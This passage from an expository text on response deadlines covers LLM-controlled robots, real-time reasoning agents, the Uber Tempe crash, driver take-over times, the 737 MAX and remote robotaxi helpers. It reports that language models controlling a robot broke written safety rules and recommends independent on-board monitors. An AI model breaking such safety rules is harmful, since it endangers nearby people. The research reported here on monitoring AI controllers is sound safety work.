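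Language models that run in the cloud have an especially long tail. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested models that could control a humanoid robot by choosing among its skills, such as walking and grasping. A written safety document required the model to check the sensors before each movement, to slow down when a person was within 1 m and to stop when a person was within 0.5 m. In the main experiment, the researchers fed the models scripted commands and artificial sensor readings, 100 commands per session. These were the times per command when the models kept their full conversation history:

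| Model | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 s | 13.0 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 s | 9.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 8.5 s |
| qwen3:8b, run locally | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest median delay of the three cloud models but the worst tail, so a designer who compared only medians would have picked the model with the longest delays.

One safety rule required the robot to stop moving when its camera disconnected, and the models had 500 milliseconds to comply. The typical cloud response took roughly nine to twelve times that long. The local model was faster, but it broke the safety rules 156 times in 500 commands, compared with 19 for GPT-4o-mini, four for Claude and none for Gemini. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the exact times will change with the model and provider.

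Bajrami and colleagues conclude that separate monitors on board the robot should enforce the time-critical rules. Each monitor is a simple program that stops the robot if a sensor reading crosses a threshold, without consulting the language model. The model would still make decisions that are hard to write as thresholds, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first. In one early run, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without ever finishing its answer. The researchers capped the number of calls at 20 per command and recommend an independent watchdog program to cut off a model that doesn't finish.

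### Fast controllers and slow planners

A monitor can react in milliseconds because its designers worked out its responses in advance. The town car could likewise carry a table of braking distances for every combination of speed and road surface, and look up the right one almost instantly. But a table contains only the situations its designers foresaw. A slower planner can handle the rest if a fast controller keeps the car safe while the planner works.

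Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this pairing with language models in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. They built Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of games that continue while the model is reasoning. In *Freeway* the model crosses lanes of moving cars, in *Snake* it collects food that soon disappears, and in *Overcooked* it cooks alongside a scripted partner. If the model has no move ready when the game advances, the game applies a default one, such as continuing in the same direction. The researchers measured time in tokens, the word fragments that a model generates, so that the results would not depend on the hardware.

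One study compared a reactive agent with a planning agent. The reactive agent used the DeepSeek V3 model to choose a move at every step, while the planning agent used the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to work out several moves at once. The study's own system, AgileThinker, runs both models in parallel. R1 reasons without interruption. Near the end of each step, V3 reads the latest state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far, and chooses a move.

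Scores ran from 0 to 1. With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent scored 0.89 on easy games and 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker scored 0.88 and 0.50. At medium difficulty, cutting the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 lowered the planning agent's score from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58.

In another test, R1's reasoning was cut off when its tokens ran out. It scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the reactive agent, because it usually had no valid move to offer when interrupted. Being able to stop a reasoning model therefore doesn't make it an anytime algorithm. AgileThinker passes the unfinished reasoning to a second model that can turn it into a move.

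AgileThinker also won when the games ran in real time, but each step lasted six minutes. The service that Wen and colleagues used took about 0.047 s per token, so the town car's whole time budget would have been enough for 34 tokens, or about one sentence.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, used games with a faster clock. Their RealtimeBench has 180 tasks in six types of game, including *Mario*, *Snake* and *Tetris*, and scores progress from 0 to 100. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, with Jev, a small, fast model that scores a fixed list of options. When the games paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51.

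| Model | Mean time to respond | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | 0.25 s | 7.42 |
| StartLux 4B | 0.28 s | 12.22 |
| Jev | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 s | 16.62 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 s | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 s | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 s | 1.51 |

The best score went to a model that took three times as long as the fastest one, so speed alone did not decide the ranking. But even that model made little progress. In one game of *Snake*, Jev chose to turn left, which was safe when it received the game state. It took 824 milliseconds to answer, but the game advanced every 667 milliseconds, so the snake had already moved when it turned, and it ran into a deadly decoy.

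Pan and colleagues then used the slow model to prepare the fast one, with a method called TORSI. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studies Jev's failures, tries other moves from saved positions with the clock stopped, and writes instructions for Jev. One instruction for *Mario* is to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev tests draft instructions at full speed, and a new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher on separate tasks.

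Two rounds raised Jev's average score from 13.51 to 24.19, and Jev improved at all six types of game. Practice made the difference, since after one round Jev averaged 13.08 with instructions based only on a study of the failures and 19.35 with instructions that both models had refined through practice. The same refined instructions raised the averages of three other models, although one of them got worse at two of the games.

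This method only works where a model can practise from saved positions. A car company could do that in a simulator but not on the road. The models received text descriptions of each game, so the response times don't include the time a car would need to process its camera images.

A third approach trains a single model to judge for itself how long to reason. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of *Frogger* and *Snake* that kept running while it reasoned. They added each new state of the game to the model's input as soon as it appeared, and they started with a slow clock that gradually sped up. In the fastest tests, the game advanced every 50 tokens. These were the results on a *Frogger* task that the models had not seen in training:

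| Training | Won | Lost because the model was late | Lost through a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for each answer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model must answer within a fixed limit | 24.2% | 0% | 75.8% |
| Real-time training | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The fixed limit removed the late answers but left the model too little reasoning to choose good moves. Real-time training let the model spend more tokens on difficult positions and fewer on easy ones. Averaged over all speeds, it earned 33% more reward on familiar tasks, and 55% more on new ones, than the best method without such training. In a separate test on *Snake*, training on a running clock alone accounted for most of the improvement at the highest speed.

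AgileThinker did badly here, averaging 18% on the new tasks. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to building it on a model trained with the game paused. Their clock also ran far faster than the one in Wen and colleagues' games, which advanced at most once every 4,000 tokens. Real-time training has a practical limit too. Nobody can slow down the physical world for a learner, so a simulator would have to provide both the gradual speeding-up and the time pressure.

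### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

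| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
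| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works, braking suppressed for 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | | | Operator takes the wheel |

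The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when it detected her. It had begun to slow slightly for a planned turn, and it hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The computer had 4.4 s between detecting the pedestrian and recognising the emergency, which is a long time for software. But every time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and had to start predicting her path again. It therefore did not steadily improve its answer with more time, as an anytime algorithm is supposed to. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

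The last moment to brake in time passed while the software was still changing its classification of the woman. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 s to arrive. Under those limits, a car at 72 km/h needs about 42 m to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 s without braking. The software recognised the emergency almost a second after braking had to begin. The NTSB estimates that an alert operator would have had a better chance, with two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, but the operator had been watching a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

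The one-second delay, which Uber called action suppression, came next. When avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limits allowed, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

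A fixed delay doesn't adjust to how much time is left. One second of checking uses a fifth of the available time when five seconds remain, but most of it when only 1.2 seconds remain. When the second was over, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, and its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The NTSB accepts that a brief pause may be reasonable in a system that makes many errors, but it found that not braking in unavoidable crashes increased the risks of testing.

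Removing only the delay would have achieved little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. If it had braked at once under the software's limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h. If the braking had built up four times as fast, it would have hit her at about 35 km/h. Most of the lost time came earlier, while the software was reclassifying her.

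The car also lacked the kind of independent fast controller that Bajrami and colleagues recommend for robots. Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off during self-driving because Volvo's radars and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Uber changed the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version kept an object's history when its classification changed and removed the one-second delay. It let braking build up at 20 m/s³ and braked even when that could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 s before the original moment of impact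 and began braking more than 4 s before it. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), which gives the car much more time to check what it has detected.

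## Estimating how long a person will take

Designers can measure how long a computer takes by running it a few thousand times, but they have to predict how long a person will take. The person may be tired, startled or looking at a phone, and the alert may come only once a year. If the car alerts its driver the moment it detects the obstacle, the driver has 1.6 s in town, or 5.0 s on the motorway, to respond before the car must brake. Whether it makes sense to ask the driver depends largely on how many drivers can answer in that time.

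### Noticing, understanding, deciding and moving

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the response to a take-over request into stages. The driver sees, hears or feels the signal, works out what is happening, chooses what to do, and returns their hands and feet to the wheel and pedals before steering or braking. On the motorway, a driver reading messages hears a chime, looks up, sees cones across the lane, checks whether the next lane is free, puts down the phone and takes the wheel.

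These stages can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still searching the road. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, changing arm posture took longer than noticing and understanding the signal, especially when the arms had far to move. But the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly varies between traffic situations, according to two studies cited in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). The extra time drivers need in a complicated situation must therefore go mostly into understanding and deciding.

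Zhang and colleagues draw on two reviews from 2000 of psychologists' research on how quickly drivers brake. Green pointed out that most experiments make each participant respond many times, which speeds up their responses. Summala distinguished drivers' ability to react quickly from their motivation to do so, because drivers usually don't hurry when they see no need to.

Studies of real traffic also suggest that drivers have no fixed reaction time. Drivers approaching another car tend to brake in response to looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining distance, according to research cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). At constant speed, looming is one divided by the time to collision. It is 0.33 per second when the town car detects its obstacle and 0.11 per second when the motorway car detects the lane closure.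 A motorway driver who glances up therefore sees much less reason to hurry, so the alert has to convey that the situation is urgent.

### What slows people down

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a take-over request, or from the critical event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean times ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s and averaged 2.72 s. Their standard deviation of 1.45 s measures variation between conditions, not between individual drivers.

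To isolate the effect of each factor, they averaged the results of experiments that changed one thing and kept the rest the same:

| Change | Effect on the mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the collision or system limit | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something hands-free, such as a mounted screen | +0.29 s |
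| Being able to expect the request | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The rows on closed eyes, traffic, expectation and the type of signal each rest on five or fewer studies.

Surprise adds about a second to a driver's response time, judging by how much faster drivers respond the second time. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition, so their averages probably underestimate how long a driver takes to respond to a first take-over request. The delay from distraction depends heavily on whether the driver is holding something. A film on a mounted screen adds about 0.3 s, but a handheld phone adds over a second, and Zhang and colleagues recommend forbidding handheld tasks wherever take-overs can be urgent.

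The effect of a long period of automated driving is harder to measure. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, distinguish fatigue from sleepiness. Long, monotonous monitoring can tire drivers without making them sleepy, and leave them with fewer mental resources for working out what is going on. Zhang and colleagues could not estimate the effect because many experiments didn't report how long the car had been driving itself. They estimated that drivers who are allowed to stop watching the road need 2.15 s on average to take over, compared with 1.62 s for drivers who have to supervise, when other conditions are the same.

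Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on how long drivers take to respond, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and less absorbed in other tasks.

People take longer to respond when they have more time. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found mean take-over times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 s when drivers had 3, 4, 6 and 7 s available. Given time, people check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over. In one experiment with a 60 s countdown, drivers took 19.8 s on average. In another, they only had to brake at a bright red stop sign and took 0.87 s. A designer therefore can't apply a response time measured with a long deadline to a short one, or the reverse.

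This literature also calls the time available the "time budget", but usually measures it up to the collision or system limit. By that definition, the motorway driver has about 9 s rather than 5.0 s.

Averages also often leave out drivers who never reacted, which makes people look faster than they are. Simulators may make people look slower, because drivers feel less at risk in them. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 s from 1,143 take-overs that four vehicle manufacturers recorded, less than half the 2.72 s from the literature. The manufacturers' means still varied, though, from 0.83 to 3.10 s.

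The newer review also lists the spread between individual drivers in several experiments. These are some of its examples:

| Drivers and situation | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task, light traffic, urgent | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Young, no other task, heavy traffic, urgent | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Young, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Older, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |
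| All ages, watching a video, light traffic, urgent, with light, sound and vibration | 1.95 s | 1.07 s |

The standard deviation is between a third and a half of the mean in most rows, so a driver who takes twice the average time is not unusual.

### First touch and regained control

Most of these experiments measure the time until the driver first does something measurable, commonly turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10% of the way. Others measure the time until a hand touches the wheel. The driver may still not understand the situation at either point.

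A fast response can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. In a 2013 experiment, Gold and co-workers gave distracted drivers 7 s to take over, which later became a common choice in research, and the drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommended allowing, on average, 6.0 s more than the 2.65 s drivers took to respond. Drivers need part of that extra time for the manoeuvre and part to understand the situation they have taken over.

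To study what happens after take-overs on real roads, Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers using systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. After removing planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights, they examined 6,206 take-overs. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases, so the hand-over time in the car's log is often later than the driver's first action.

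In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Among drivers who braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after the switch-off.

The result shows that the danger usually continues after a hand-over, but it doesn't show that the drivers did worse than the system would have done. When a car is closing in on another, the margin keeps shrinking until someone brakes hard enough, and drivers tend to step in when things are already getting worse. Wang and Zhou also found that take-overs were more likely when the system let the car ahead loom larger than a human driver would have. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, so someone who has been reading would probably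 need longer.

### Planning for slow answers

Nobody responds in zero seconds, most response times are fairly short, and a few are very long. A lognormal distribution has this shape. It assumes that the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve, and it needs only the median response time and the standard deviation of the logarithm.

For illustration, take a median of 2.7 s and a spread of 0.5. About two thirds of drivers then answer between 1.6 and 4.5 s after the alert. The probability of an answer within t seconds is

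P(t) = Φ((ln t − ln 2.7) / 0.5),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the motorway budget of 5.0 s, the expression in brackets is 1.23, and Φ(1.23) is 0.89. Applied to the two scenes, the formula gives:

| Time available | Where it comes from | Drivers who answer in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | Town, wet road | Under 1% |
| 1.0 s | Town, dry road, after the 0.63 s safety margin | 2% |
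| 1.6 s | Town, dry road | 15% |
| 2.2 s | Motorway, if all three measurement errors occur together | 34% |
| 5.0 s | Motorway | 89% |
| 10 s | For comparison | 99.6% |

The median and the spread are both rough estimates. A median of 2.7 s gives a mean of 3.1 s, which is somewhat slower than the average experiment. The difference makes some allowance for the drivers who never reacted. Fourteen of the studies in the meta-analysis reported both a mean and a median, and the mean was 1.123 times the median. In a lognormal distribution, that ratio corresponds to a spread of 0.48. Spreads calculated for the experiments that Liang and colleagues list range from 0.26 to 0.56.

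The spread has a large effect on the slow end. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves the median unchanged but cuts the share of motorway drivers who answer in time from 89% to 81%. A handheld phone shifts the whole curve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it lengthens the take-over time by about 26%, which would cut the share from 89% to 78%. The share would also fall to 78% if drivers needed one more second after first touching the controls to brake properly.

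If a designer allowed only the mean response time, 3.1 s, 40% of drivers would not have answered by then. The sensible design figure is therefore a high percentile. In this distribution, 95% of drivers answer within 6.1 s and 99% within 8.6 s, so the motorway car's 5.0 s is too short for either. To give 95% of drivers enough time, the car would have to detect the lane closure from about 280 m instead of 250 m, and for 99%, from about 350 m. The town car would have to detect its obstacle from about 105 m, two and a half times the actual distance, to give 95% enough time. Reliable detection at that range would be difficult on a street with parked cars and corners.

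Analysts in the nuclear industry use a similar check to decide whether they can rely on people. They compare the time available before damage becomes unavoidable with the time a crew needs to notice a fault, diagnose it and act, and they count on the crew only if there is enough time to spare. Power stations often have minutes or hours, but the comparison works for seconds too. In the motorway scene, a designer who wants an answer from 95% of drivers needs 6.1 s but has only 5.0 s.

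No percentile of response times covers everyone. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages don't show how much time is safe. A curve fitted to alert volunteers leaves such drivers out. If one driver in fifty never responds, waiting 10 s instead of 5.0 s raises the share who respond from 87% to nearly 98%, but waiting longer gains almost nothing because nearly all the remaining drivers will never respond.

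### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Aircraft makers also have to assume a response time when they decide how dangerous a failure is. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. One faulty sensor could trigger it. The pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, the software pushed the nose down again five seconds after they stopped.

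Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls and follow a procedure they knew by heart. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, as MCAS would have. It did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the test pilots got none of the other warnings that failure would set off.

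The NTSB gives no number of seconds, but the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft says FAA guidance indicated that pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that the "major" rating was based partly on Boeing's belief that pilots would respond within that time. Yet in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents, but the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that the company had told the FAA.

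Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights a false sensor reading made the captain's control column shake, the warning for an approaching stall, and set off alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. When the crews retracted the flaps, MCAS also began pushing the nose down.

Both crews responded within seconds, as Boeing had assumed, but didn't complete the diagnosis and the procedure that were supposed to follow. The Ethiopian captain began to counter the first nose-down push about three seconds after it ended, though only partly. The crew then discussed the switches that cut power to the stabiliser and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling back. Half a minute before impact, the power was apparently back on, and MCAS pushed the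 nose down again. The Lion Air crew countered more than twenty pushes in about six minutes, the last few incompletely. The crew on that aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault. After several pushes, the captain cut the power, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again, and they landed safely.

A sudden shock may also slow people's thinking for much longer than four seconds. The House Transportation Committee cites a 2016 dissertation that concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

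The NTSB, which did not fault the accident crews, recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reconsider every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts that could sound at once. It recommended the same for other makers of US-certified transport aircraft. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and to set standards for systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

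Congress turned part of this into law in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, makers of new large airliners must show that they have used realistic response times, backed by test data or other technical validation and by the scientific consensus on human factors. The requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues certain regulations. The agency later aimed to revise its guidance on estimating pilots' reaction times by the end of 2025, Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*.

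*Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (December 2025), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, notes that regulators ask for a representative set of pilots but give no detailed criteria for choosing one. Airline pilots are generally a better stand-in for the people who will fly the aircraft than manufacturers' test pilots, who have special training. Boeing has proposed a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings on the next model, the 737-10, according to an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2025). That might help a crew facing a false alarm to think.

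### Helpers at the end of a data link

A robotaxi has no driver to ask, but it can contact a person at a remote desk. In 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long their signals take to travel between vehicle and helper. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) contains these one-way delays, in milliseconds:

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
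| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, helpers in the US | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, helpers abroad | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 to the helper, 80 back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure.

Waymo's link to its helpers abroad would take about 0.5 s to carry the request and return the answer. If helpers responded as quickly as the drivers in the illustrative distribution, this would reduce the share of answers that arrive within the motorway car's 5.0 s from 89% to 85%. With May Mobility's worst-case delay in both directions, the share would be 78%. In the town scene, 0.5 s is almost a third of the budget, and only 4% of answers would arrive in time. A link with no delay would raise that only to 15%, because most of the delay is the person's response time.

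A remote helper may well be slower than a driver. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its helpers answer specific requests from the vehicles and do not watch them continuously. About 70 helpers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. When a request arrives, the helper may still be busy with another car, and then has to look at the scene from scratch. None of the companies' figures include either delay.

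Latency matters more when the helper drives. A remote driver steers by images that are always slightly old, so the delay affects every correction, whereas it affects a helper who gives advice only once per answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m. Of the seven companies, Tesla lets its helpers take direct control, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Most of the others say that their helpers only advise and that the vehicle can reject bad advice.

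That safeguard doesn't always work. A Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote helper and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether an outdated image was to blame, but the helper may have misjudged what was on the screen. The senator has announced legislation that would set standards for link delay and helpers' qualifications. A limit on link delay alone would not cover the time helpers need to understand a scene.

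## Choosing between waiting and acting

A person's answer may be better than anything the machine could choose alone, but a vehicle that waits for it has less road left in which to act, and sometimes no answer comes. To decide whether the machine should wait, a designer has to assign a value to the person's decision, a value to the machine's own, and a loss to each second of delay.

### What a wait is worth

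Suppose the machine asks its question at time zero and sets a time-out τ. If the person answers at some earlier time t, the machine carries out the person's decision, which is worth H, and pays C(t) for the delay. If nobody has answered by τ, the machine carries out its own choice, which is worth M, and pays C(τ). Scerri and colleagues, whose software for a research group came up earlier, calculate the expected value of such a plan as

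∫₀^τ p(t) [H − C(t)] dt + [1 − P(τ)] [M − C(τ)].

Here P(t) is the probability of an answer within t seconds, and p(t) is the rate at which that probability is growing at time t. Acting at once is worth M, so the value of asking is whatever the plan adds to M. If each second of delay costs a fixed amount c, that comes to

V(τ) = (H − M) P(τ) − c W(τ),

where W(τ) is the average time the machine ends up waiting. It is shorter than τ because some people answer early.

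Now take a machine that has reached τ without an answer. Waiting a little longer costs c per second. In return, the machine has some chance per second, r(τ), of an answer from a person who has not yet given one, and that answer would be worth H − M more than its own choice. It should therefore keep waiting as long as

r(τ) × (H − M) > c.

This is the rule for the value of computation again, with a person in place of another calculation.

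This example uses the illustrative distribution of response times, with a median of 2.7 s and a spread of 0.5. It assumes that the person's answer is worth 10 units more than the machine's and that each second of delay subtracts 1 unit.

| Longest wait | Where it comes from | Gain from answers | Average time waited | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | Town, wet road | 0.07 | 0.80 s | −0.7 |
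| 1.6 s | Town, dry road | 1.48 | 1.55 s | −0.1 |
| 2.2 s | Motorway, if all three measurement errors occur | 3.41 | 2.00 s | +1.4 |
| 5.0 s | Motorway | 8.91 | 2.89 s | +6.0 |

A very short wait is worse than no wait because the machine loses value during a period when hardly anyone can answer. Half a second after the alert, the chance of an answer is about 0.5% per second. It rises to 11% per second after one second, 46% after two and 69% after five. With a 10-unit advantage, waiting gains more than it loses only once the chance passes 10% per second, which happens after about 0.96 s. A time-out at that moment is the worst choice, with a value of −0.8, because the machine stops waiting just as answers begin to arrive.

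A machine that reapplied the rule at every moment would never ask anyone, because the chance of an answer is almost zero at the start. The designer therefore has to estimate the value of the whole wait in advance. Under these assumptions, the wait breaks even at a little over 1.6 s, so the designer should either allow more time than that or not ask.

### When the answer flips

The 10 units are invented, so it matters how the result changes with them.

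| Person's advantage | Wait up to 0.8 s | Wait up to 1.6 s | Wait up to 5.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| 5 units | −0.8 | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| 10 units | −0.7 | −0.1 | +6.0 |
| 20 units | −0.6 | +1.4 | +14.9 |
| Advantage needed to break even | 107 | 10.5 | 3.2 |

The choice depends only on the ratio of the advantage to the cost per second, so the last row also gives the answer in seconds. The driver's decision has to be worth more than 3.2 seconds of delay on the motorway, 10.5 seconds on a dry town road, and almost two minutes on a wet one.

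In the town car's computing example, a wrong decision carried a penalty of 20 points, and delay carried a penalty of one point for every extra 1 m/s² of braking. On that scale, waiting up to 1.6 s for a person is worthwhile only if the person's answer is worth about 31 points more than the machine's. If the first 0.8 s don't count, because the computer would spend them analysing the obstacle anyway, the figure is still about 22. A better answer can save at most the 20-point penalty for a wrong decision, so the town car should not ask.

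Under the rule, the machine on the motorway would wait indefinitely if the car did not have to brake. At 5.0 s, the expected gain from waiting another second is still about 7 units, against a loss of 1 from the delay. Both results assume that every driver eventually answers. If one driver in fifty never does, the probability that a silent driver is one of them rises from 2% at the start to 16% after 5.0 s and 82% after 10 s. As this probability rises, the chance of an answer in the next second falls, so a machine with no obstacle ahead should stop waiting after about 10 s.

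### Gentle slopes and cliffs

A fixed penalty per second of delay suits a car that has to brake a little harder the later it starts. In other systems, delay does no harm until the deadline, after which a decision is useless. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a simulated inspection line in which each part reaches a sorting gate 400 milliseconds after the camera sees it, and passes unless a decision arrives first. An exact decision program's cost stayed at 0.03 per part with up to 380 milliseconds of added delay. A fast model trained to imitate the program cost 0.84 more per part even with no added delay, and it let 11.2% of the defective parts through.

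With a deadline like this, the designer should let a better decision-maker use almost all of the time, but leave a margin because the fast model began to miss parts before the nominal deadline. The model's answers usually took 3.7 milliseconds, but when four simulations shared one computer, one in a hundred took more than 66 milliseconds. A machine that waits for a person over a data link has the same problem, with longer delays.

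If the machine's own choice also improves during the wait, the gain per second in M goes on the left side of the rule, and waiting can be worthwhile even if the person is unlikely to answer. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where it can be best to hold back an instruction until it is clearer whether to climb or descend. In the paper's own model, delay is the best policy when the options are hard to tell apart at first and the penalty for waiting is fairly small.

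### One person, many machines

The discussion so far has assumed that asking a person has no downside. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds a penalty for each consultation, so asking an expert is worthwhile only when the expected reduction in error exceeds the penalty. A fixed penalty is too simple when the expert is a person at a remote desk. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes this point for language models that refer hard cases to human experts. If the experts have limited capacity, the penalty for referring a case depends on how busy they are at that moment.

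Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several software agents that send their questions to the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. It can search old records for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only now and then and answers one question at a time. An agent that finds the information after asking can withdraw its question.

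Searching has the same weakness as waiting for a silent driver, because each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the information, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point the agent should stop looking and ask.

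Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately always puts the questions in the best order, because the right order depends on everything else in the queue. Their method estimates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. They also found that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking earlier, since the person can answer while it works.

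The result carries over only partly to a robotaxi fleet, because delaying a purchase by an hour loses money gradually, while a car that waits past the last safe moment crashes. The model also assumes that the person's answers are always correct. Still, the result suggests that a helper who serves 43 vehicles should not take requests simply in order of arrival, and that a vehicle should take into account the delay its question causes other vehicles.

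### Passing a decision back and forth

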